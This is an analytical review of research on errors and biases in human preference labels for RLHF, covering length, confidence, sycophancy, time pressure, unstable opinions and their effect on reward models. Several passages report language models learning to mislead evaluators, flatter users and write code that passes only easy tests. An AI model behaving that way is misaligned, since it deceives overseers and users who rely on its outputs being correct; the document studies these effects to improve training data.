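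The experiment established that annotators preferred copied summaries and that models trained on their choices copied far more. That annotators were taking a shortcut is a conjecture, because the paper has no record of what they read, how long they took or why they chose each summary. Part of the result may also have a more innocent explanation. The researchers cut each source to 500 tokens (about 375 words), but the people who wrote the human summaries could use the full text. Annotators who saw only the shortened text would have been right, under their instructions, to reject a summary containing facts from the missing part. The researchers did not report how accurate the human-written summaries were. A cleaner test would compare copied sentences with equally accurate paraphrases, since an annotator checking only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the copy.

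Eye-tracking could supply some of the missing evidence. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) follows an annotator's gaze across the prompt and both answers before they choose one. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the annotator focused on a strange remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon and chose the answer that contained it.

### Separating shortcuts from tastes

Annotators may favour long answers because they skim and length is visible at a glance, or because they read every word and find that long answers explain more. The labels are the same in both cases, but only the skimmers are making an error by the standard of their own careful judgment.

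Giving annotators more time, more knowledge or a stronger reason to get the answer right can separate low-effort bias from real taste, because the bias should shrink while the taste should persist. Knowledge is the least clear of these tests because it can also change tastes. A programmer may prefer a terse answer that a beginner finds useless, even when both have read it carefully.

### Length and formatting

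Annotators' labels show a fairly small preference for longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference. In WebGPT, a set of 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions, this rule matched annotators' labels 55.7% of the time. It matched more often in two datasets without paid annotators. The rate was 59.6% where the preferences came from votes on a technical forum, and 63.1% where a program had generated both the answers and the preferences. Low annotator effort cannot explain the imbalance in the program-generated dataset.

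Very little carelessness would be enough to explain the WebGPT figure. If careful annotators chose the longer answer half the time and careless ones always did, the rule would reach 55.7% when annotators were careless on about 11% of pairs. It could also reach that figure if everyone read carefully and slightly preferred more detail. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found an even weaker effect in the preference data it examined, with chosen answers averaging about three words longer than rejected ones.

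In *Cheems*, annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate but the shorter one when it was very large, although the effect was not strong. This pattern fits taste better than a crude shortcut, because people who want enough detail but not too much would choose this way. Someone who simply picked the longer answer should find the choice easiest when the gap is widest.

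Annotators may also prefer longer answers as a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the English part of HelpSteer3 led to longer answers, which they attribute to a preference for length in the labels. They had not selected annotators for specific expertise on the general questions in that dataset, and they suspect that many of these annotators preferred answers suitable for beginners. They did not test this by giving the same pairs to specialists.

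*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used a statistical method to find labels in HH-RLHF that seemed to reflect a bias towards length or flattery. Four people then judged the suspicious pairs again without seeing the original labels. The researchers concluded that biased labels are not uncommon in real data. However, two of the four had co-written the paper, and the study did not vary time or pay. Where the four disagreed with an original label, they may therefore have read more closely or just had a different idea of what is helpful, as the researchers acknowledge.

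There is less evidence on formatting. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that visitors may favour answers that are longer, sound more confident or contain more emojis. Some may vote without reading both answers, and the speed at which an answer appears may also affect the vote. The paper does not measure these possible biases, and it describes many of them as ordinary human tendencies rather than labelling errors.

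*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports four studies of structure, jargon, length and flattery with paid participants. To encourage care, the instructions required a detailed justification and warned that careless submissions could not be accepted. All four studies used the same instructions, so they can't show whether the warning reduced any bias.

### Confident tone

The experiment by Hosking and colleagues gives stronger evidence of error because it has a standard of correctness to compare the annotations with. The researchers gave language models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of annotators scored the answers' overall quality, and another marked specific faults, such as factual errors and repetition. The researchers collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. Because an instruction about tone might also change how many mistakes a model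 makes, they carefully checked 300 examples for each type of fault themselves.

Annotators missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. In cautious answers, annotators reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. A preference for confident writing could explain a higher overall score, but whether a statement is false doesn't depend on preference, so these annotators were making mistakes.

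Annotators may have got this wrong for several reasons. Checking a fact takes much more work than noticing that a model has refused to answer, and annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a chance-corrected scale). In an earlier part of the study, they also marked the planted off-topic answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge truth independently of the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence every later judgment. This would look like straightlining in the data even if the annotator had considered each question.

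The researchers probably differed from the annotators in care, knowledge and motivation, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. It does suggest that annotators partly rely on a confident tone instead of checking. The same study found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did, so a developer who collects only preferences may never see the problem.

### Agreement with the user

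A model that tells users what they want to hear is called sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of this behaviour in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the annotator had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

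The researchers then ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that convincingly endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were not defending their own beliefs, so flattery cannot easily explain their mistakes. They were also barred from looking anything up, so the experiment shows how people choose when they can't check, but not whether they would have checked if allowed.

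People who judge answers to their own questions may be biased for reasons other than low effort. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises studies in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, were more willing to use the models again and considered them less biased. Giving users more time might not remove this preference, because they may have understood the answers and enjoyed them.

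Agreeing with the user is also often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The study covered HH-RLHF, votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

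| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes a contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

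Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the figures do not support the idea that annotators generally reward flattery. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests, they preferred agreement much more strongly for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena has the most worrying figure, but its voters are unpaid members of the public judging answers to their own prompts.

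The rows on stakes offer a rough version of the test for low effort, since people presumably have more reason to care about consequential questions. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement nearly disappears when the stakes are high, as expected if carelessness caused part of it. In Chatbot Arena it doubles, which looks more like voters wanting support on matters important to them. Neither pattern is conclusive, because nobody assigned stakes at random and serious conversations differ from trivial ones in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the differences between datasets also reflect who made the judgments and what the instructions asked.

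### Judging against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that annotators can make serious errors while working hard. In one task, 35 people recruited through the freelance platform Upwork had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a story, with a model arguing for one of them. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a model worked. A correct judgment earned $3 instead of $1.50 on the stories, and up to $9 on the programs.

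The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF. They trained one version of the story model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. The false approval rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task | Wrong judgments, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
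| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Low effort does not explain the increase. People used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the time limit forced them to take shortcuts. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or around 15 minutes of reading at an ordinary pace, so three minutes was enough for about a fifth of the text. The questions were answerable with enough time, since the correct answers came from people who had worked without a limit.

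In the programming task, unlike in the 2019 summarisation project, researchers observed people taking a shortcut. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas before it they typically failed the first. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so people depended more on their tests.

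Ordinary RLHF may not have produced this behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the story model was given such short extracts during training that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the general-reward version with a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. They did not repeat the human study, which still shows how often people under time pressure accept persuasive wrong answers, although the model that gave those answers was trained in an unusual way.

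Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the skill of their evaluators, and they leave different levels of ability as a question for later work. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) provides better evidence that time itself matters, though on a related task. People with sufficient time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information than people with too little. But even with sufficient time and no AI assistance, they averaged only 44% on trustworthiness, and those who could consult a language model throughout averaged 34%.

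*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested 307 people on labels with known correct answers, offering half of them an incentive, and found that clear rules and higher pay improved performance. None of these experiments randomly assigned time limits or rewards to people judging the same pairs of answers, then measured whether they still favoured length, confidence or agreement. Without such an experiment, a developer who finds one of these biases in preference labels can't tell how much of it better working conditions would remove.

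## Telling low effort from unstable or missing opinions

An annotator may read both answers carefully and still have no opinion about which is better, or form one that would be different the next day. The resulting label looks just like a careless one, but more time or better pay would not fix it, because the annotator has no stable judgment to report.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have worked hard on how to combine preference labels but have hardly examined whether the labels record preferences at all. They draw on sixty years of work in psychology and survey research, which suggests several reasons besides low effort why a label may not record a preference.

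### Four reasons a label may not record a preference

With low effort, the annotator would have had a firm judgment to report after reading properly, so anything that restores care can recover it.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964 after finding that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. On some issues, many respondents seemed to answer almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people answer without an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. An annotator may have no preference between two polite replies to "Hello" but still has to choose one. The remedy is to let annotators say that they have no preference, and to leave those pairs out of training.

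The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made preferences and construct them on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. They may choose A over B but give B the higher number when asked to score both, and they react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. An annotator comparing a blunt answer with a tactful one might choose the blunt one after a run of evasive answers and the tactful one after a run of rude ones. Such a label carries some information because the annotator weighed real features of the answers. More care would not settle the choice, but a narrower question might, such as which answer is more accurate.

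Finally, annotators may interpret the criterion differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can work carefully and give the same label every time, so asking them again doesn't reveal the difference. The developer has to interview annotators about how they understood the instructions, or test whether some groups respond differently to particular items, and then rewrite the criterion.

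Disagreement is real when two annotators read the criterion the same way, do the work and still stand by opposite judgments. Neither label is wrong, so the developer has to decide whose preference the model should follow, or train it to represent both.

| Cause | Would the annotator repeat the label? | What would change it | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Half the time if guessing; usually if following a habit | More care | Better working conditions, checks on effort |
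| Non-attitude | About half the time, unless a habit decides | Almost anything | A "no preference" option |
| Constructed preference | Often, if nothing around the question changes | Wording, order, earlier items | Narrower questions, varied wording |
| Different reading | Yes | A clearer definition | Rewritten instructions |
| Real disagreement | Yes | New arguments or information | Keep both judgments |

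A missing opinion can also lead to low effort, because an annotator with no opinion has little reason to read closely.

### Why repeating a question is not enough

Self-consistency seems the natural test, but the same result can have different causes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of their preferences after three days. Suppose that they had firm preferences but judged only a share η of pairs with care and tossed a coin on the rest. Two careful judgments always match and any other combination matches half the time, so

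self-consistency = η² + (1 − η²)/2 = (1 + η²)/2

Suppose participants with stable preferences compare the same two answers twice, choosing carefully 60% of the time and guessing at random otherwise. Their two choices would match 68% of the time. The match rate would also be 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) if participants were careful every time but formed their preferences afresh, favouring the same answer with a probability of 80%. A developer would want to improve working conditions in the first case and the question in the second.

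That study gives some reason to doubt that carelessness was the whole explanation. Participants judged answers to their own past questions, so they had more reason to care than most annotators do. The measure also counted a change from a preference to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, although such a change does not reverse the preference.

Letting annotators mark ties can help distinguish a missing preference from an opposite one. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. The researchers excluded one annotator for agreeing less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When both annotators picked a side, they agreed well (average kappa 0.68). Without a tie option, some of the disagreements between a tie and a definite choice would have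 looked like opposite preferences.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to language models and score the answers. Participants used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the system recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States each score 150 requests to an AI assistant on a scale from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

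Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a person's score shifts. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both counts include differences that may be reasonable. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, the participant may have scored two answers differently because one was better. The paper's appendix also reports a much larger count at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (55%), and does not explain why it is larger. PRISM showed participants up to four models' answers to each opening message, so its 8,011 conversations contain up to about 48,000 pairs of different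 answers to the same message. If the larger pool consists mainly of these pairs, it mostly shows participants rating different answers differently, as they were asked to do. The claim that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs appears to come from this pool.

In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs were the same request in different words and that the prompts in the other four differed in harmfulness. For example, one prompt was about how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner was about teenagers. Scores within these four pairs should differ, and by the rules in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations were correct because the annotator gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

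The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

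One annotator scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the averages for that pair differ by 15 points, which suggests that annotators as a group saw a difference in harm. That difference may be real, since Li and colleagues wrote eleven versions of each request at graded levels of harm. The security pair is stronger evidence of unstable judgments, although it is only one pair. Its averages are nearly the same, yet more than a fifth of annotators shifted by over 30 points, in directions that largely cancelled out, as would be expected if their judgments were unstable. In a survey of 15 people by Ghafouri and colleagues, two (about 13%) shifted by at least 15 points when the wording changed.

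### The 44 cases behind the non-attitude figure

To find out what lay behind the inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They classified each one by judging the prompt, the answer and the scores:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
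| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% rate of non-attitudes applies only to cases selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are in general. The classification also depended on whether they could imagine a reasonable preference about the content. They could imagine none for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. A participant who skimmed, or clicked through the easiest items without thinking, would have been put in the same category.

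The way PRISM collected scores suggests more ordinary explanations for some cases. After the first message, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, so two identical answers could have appeared on one screen rather than on separate occasions. Kirk and colleagues also found a spike of scores at 50, from sliders that participants had not moved. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50. An untouched slider may mean that the participant made little effort or saw no need to score the same text twice, but it doesn't show that they had no opinion. The matching also ignored the earlier conversation, even though "You're welcome" may deserve a different score after good advice than after bad advice.

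The results are also hard to translate into preference labels, because a change in score doesn't always change which answer someone prefers. If someone scores an answer 87 one day and 54 the next, it still beats a rival they score 40 both times. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is more demanding than comparing and adds noise. Pairwise choices may therefore be more stable than these scores, though a shift of a few points can reverse the label on a close pair.

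### Do consistent annotators judge harm more strictly?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency leans in one direction. For each PluriHarms annotator they calculated an inconsistency ratio within themes such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that annotator's scores

A ratio of 1 means an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as among randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and average score was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random error, the less consistent annotators should not have been more lenient.

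However, a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean unstable judgment. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm, so a theme can contain both mild and severe requests. An annotator who reads each request closely may score them very differently and so have a high ratio. One who enters 95 whenever a prompt mentions children will have a low ratio and look consistent. The split between the two halves could therefore partly separate people who judge the details from people who judge by topic, which is a typical shortcut.

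The 100-point limit on scores may also produce part of the correlation. Suppose one annotator scores five severe prompts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Another ranks them the same way but is 30 points stricter, so has to enter 90 once and 100 four times. The second annotator's variance is 16 rather than 200, although they are no more consistent. Dividing by the annotator's own baseline corrects for this if they score everything near 100, because random sets of their scores also vary little. Such people were probably rare, since annotators gave clearly harmless prompts an average of 7. The correction is incomplete for someone who scores severe themes near 100 but spreads scores across mild ones. Their ratio falls in the severe themes and may rise in the mild ones, so the effect on the correlation depends on the mix of themes.

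The paper overstates the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Its abstract gives a shift of over 13 points in average scores, but 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

The abstract also reports that removing these annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the test included all 150 prompts, 17 changes would be 11.3%. The published 18.6% is almost exactly both sets of changes added together, 28 out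 of 150.

Some verdicts would flip with any smaller group of annotators, so the natural comparison is with randomly chosen halves, but the paper does not report one. Verdicts on borderline prompts flip most easily, and Li and colleagues chose 64% of their prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, so the effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

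### Whether inattention explains the results

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random error or disengagement cannot fully explain their annotators' inconsistency. They say it persists among people who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently, and that it varies with the wording and type of content.

The attention checks in PluriHarms were too few to rule out occasional carelessness. Li and colleagues included three instructed questions that told annotators to give a score within a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any of them. Suppose an annotator reads 80% of prompts and clicks at random on the others. A random click lands in a range that wide about a fifth of the time, so this person has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 chance of passing one check and a 0.84³, or about 59%, chance of passing all three. The checks would remove most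 people who read nothing but keep many who skip one prompt in five.

The unambiguous items don't rule out low effort either. Annotators gave an average of 92 to three clearly harmful prompts and 7 to three harmless ones, but a glance is enough to tell a request about car bombs from one about a résumé. Krosnick's theory predicts that people take shortcuts when a task becomes difficult. Sensitivity to wording is also consistent with skimming, since someone who reads only the alarming words will react when those words change.

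Other results in the paper support the reply better. In a statistical model, the inconsistency ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008). A small group of habitually careless people should have produced large differences between annotators. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, and bad annotators formed no separate cluster. Removing a few people is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. But effort can also vary with the subject, and some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others.

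At least some of the differences between people were stable. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 100 of one person's scores and asked it to predict the other 50. The model's average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average scores instead. Pure non-attitudes would not be predictable. Part of the improvement may come from learning how each person used the scale, such as a habit of giving high scores, and an error of 20 points still leaves a lot unexplained.

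### Secretly swapped choices

Wu adapted a psychology method known as choice blindness to test whether annotators notice when someone changes their choice. In the original version, people chose between photographs of faces, and then the photographs were swapped so that they explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

In Wu's study, 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed only the answer the participant had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps.

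Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results by hand. Of the 182 that did not mention a swap, 69 fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, 42 fitted the substituted answer, and 71 were too vague to match either. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown a rival answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

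The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because participants made each choice with both answers in front of them and the swap came afterwards. To report the swap, they had to remember which text they had picked, suspect that the page was wrong and be willing to say so. Someone can compare two answers well and still forget their wording a minute later. The 69 justifications that fitted the original choice suggest that many participants remembered their reasons even though they did not object. Nine people who never objected also described the swap in a questionnaire at the end.

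Wu argues that annotators who notice that their answer was swapped but stay silent produce the same corrupted training signal as those who don't notice. That would be true if a labelling system swapped answers, but ordinary systems don't, so the developer keeps the annotator's original choice. In Wu's separate experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, however, the reward models did learn from the wrong choices.

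The experiment offers some indirect evidence about how strong the original preferences were. In earlier studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, perhaps because they already had opinions on those subjects. The much lower rate in Wu's study could mean that many participants cared little which answer won, or that the answers were forgettable. To tell these explanations apart, Wu would have needed to show participants the same pairs again and check whether those who missed the swaps also changed their choices more often. Wu leaves this test for future work.

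An annotator can write a plausible justification for a choice they never made. When annotators didn't notice that their choice had been swapped, their justifications were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write. Developers who require written justifications as proof of careful work therefore can't detect this problem from length or timing.

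## Working out what label error does to the trained model

A reward model learns only from labels, so a random label has the same effect on training whether the annotator was bored or had no opinion. What matters is whether the wrong labels tend to favor some feature of the answers, because the model then learns to reward that feature as well. Otherwise, the gaps between its scores shrink, but better answers still score higher.

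### Random error shrinks the scores

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that the better one is chosen. If careful annotators choose it 84% of the time, the figure that an agreement rate of 73% implied under the simplest assumptions, the gap is ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66. If annotators choose at random on 20% of items, the better answer wins 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 77.2% of the labels, and the gap falls to ln(0.772/0.228) = 1.22.

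Coin-toss labels leave the better answer with the higher score, but they shrink large score gaps the most. If every careful judge preferred the same answer, perfect labels would keep widening the gap. With 20% coin tosses, however, that answer wins at most 90% of all labels, and the gap can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. A reward model trained on such labels therefore understates how bad a terrible answer is.

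More labels can restore the lost precision. Coin tosses reduce the better answer's lead over an even split to η times its original size, while the random variation in a share of labels falls only with the square root of their number. For close pairs, detecting the lead as reliably as before therefore takes about 1/η² times as many labels, or 1.56 times at an effort rate of 80%. The factor is closer to two for pairs as clear as those in the example, because coin tosses also make the split more even, which increases the variation in the labels.

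An effort rate of 80% reverses only 10% of labels, but the cost rises steeply after that:

| Labels reversed | Effort rate | Labels needed, compared with full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

The order of the answers is safest when annotators compare every answer with every other equally often, because a Bradley-Terry fit then ranks answers by how many comparisons they win. Real datasets often compare an answer only once and leave the reward model to generalise, and there the usual loss comes with no such guarantee. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, study a loss that does have one. For any pair, its penalties for the two possible labels add up to a constant C. If L is the penalty under the correct label and a share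 e of labels is reversed, the expected penalty is

(1 − e)L + e(C − L) = (1 − 2e)L + eC

so the scores that minimise L are still the best ones as long as e is below one half. Muslimani and colleagues prove a version for error rates that differ from pair to pair. The two Bradley-Terry penalties have no constant sum. It grows with the gap between the scores, so a reversed label punishes a confident, correct score heavily and pulls it back. Their experiments used simulated control tasks and a racing game, so they don't show how much this matters for language models. For preference training itself, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* derives guarantees under mislabelling and uncertain judgments, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt the loss to random flips.

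### A shared habit becomes part of the reward

Suppose instead that annotators always pick the longer answer on the same 20% of items, and that the longer answer is better in half of the pairs.

| Pairs | Share of labels the better answer wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 0.672 + 0.20 = 87.2% | 1.92 |
| Better answer is shorter | 67.2% | 0.72 |

To see what a reward model makes of this, let q be +1 if answer A is the better one and −1 if it is the worse, and let l be +1 if A is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The model fits

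log-odds of choosing A = w_q × q + w_l × l

The two rows of the table give w_q + w_l = 1.92 and w_q − w_l = 0.72, so the weight on quality is 1.32 and the weight on length is 0.60. Careful labels would have given weights of 1.66 and 0.

The model ranks all these pairs correctly because quality still outweighs length. On closer pairs, it can rank a better but shorter answer below a longer one, because the shorter answer wins a share ηp of the labels, which is less than half whenever p is below 1/(2η). At an effort rate of 80%, the longer answer wins most of the labels on every pair where fewer than 62.5% of careful judges would have preferred the shorter one. Liu and colleagues found no clear favourite in most pairs of three public datasets, so such pairs are common.

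Buying more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The estimated weight on length would be 0.60 in both cases, give or take 0.16 with 1,000 pairs and 0.02 with 100,000. The estimate still reflects the habit because the habit is in the data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues the same for biases that come from the state annotators are in while they judge. These biases have a consistent direction, concentrate on certain prompts, and can affect many annotators who work under the same conditions, so averaging across annotators may not cancel them.

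The lean here is stronger than in WebGPT, with longer answers winning 60% of the labels instead of 55.7%.

### Optimisation enlarges the bias

A 60 to 40 split in the labels can become a much more uneven split in the model's answers. Developers usually train the policy to maximise its reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so a small β means strong optimisation. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward.

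Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, and length has nothing to do with quality. A long answer scores 0.60 more than an equally good short one, so training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(0.60/β):

| β | Long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

With careful labels, the share would stay at 50% for every β. Random error is easier to correct than bias. It shrinks the gap from 1.66 to 1.22, which has the same effect on these pairs as raising β by 36%, so the developer can undo it by lowering β. With biased labels, lowering β makes the answers longer.

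Long answers are a serious problem when padding makes them worse. If reward is linear in the features, adding a unit of length raises the policy's reward as long as it lowers quality by less than 0.60/1.32, or 46%, of the difference between a better and a worse answer. The policy can also learn to pad more easily than it can learn to be right. Training can take the policy well beyond the lengths annotators saw, and the reward model may keep rewarding length there when no annotator would have.

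Trained models do drift this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies in which models trained on preferences wrote longer answers than those in their training data, or wrote steadily longer answers as training went on. It also argues that reward models rely on several correlated surface features, so suppressing one can shift the pressure to another. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. Unlike in the example, nothing in a trained reward model shows which part of the weight on length comes from carelessness.

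The evidence on flattery is less direct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier evidence was mostly observational and often left unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or both had made models more agreeable. The paper offers a theoretical account in which optimisation amplifies what the comparisons put into the reward.

### Reversing labels on purpose

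To measure how much label error harms a trained model, researchers reverse some of the labels in a dataset and retrain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure of drawing a fixed share of pairs uniformly at random and swapping "chosen" with "rejected" in each.

In an influential early experiment at Google, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated the judgments of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They had a much smaller model write eight answers to each prompt and grouped the answers into four pairs. The reward model labelled the pairs, and the researchers corrupted its labels in one of three ways: reversing them uniformly at random, making reversals more likely on pairs with close scores, or adding random amounts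 to the scores before comparing them. They then trained the small model with DPO and counted how often the reward model scored its new answers above its old ones.

All three kinds of error did similar harm at the same rate, as the derivation suggests, since none of them favoured a particular feature. Below a 30% error rate, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The larger figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, is not a general rule, because the loss gets that steep only when the labels are nearly useless. The table of labels needed shows why. Going from 10% to 20% reversed labels less than doubles the number required, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples it. Even at 45%, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons, and only completely random labels made it worse than it was before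 training.

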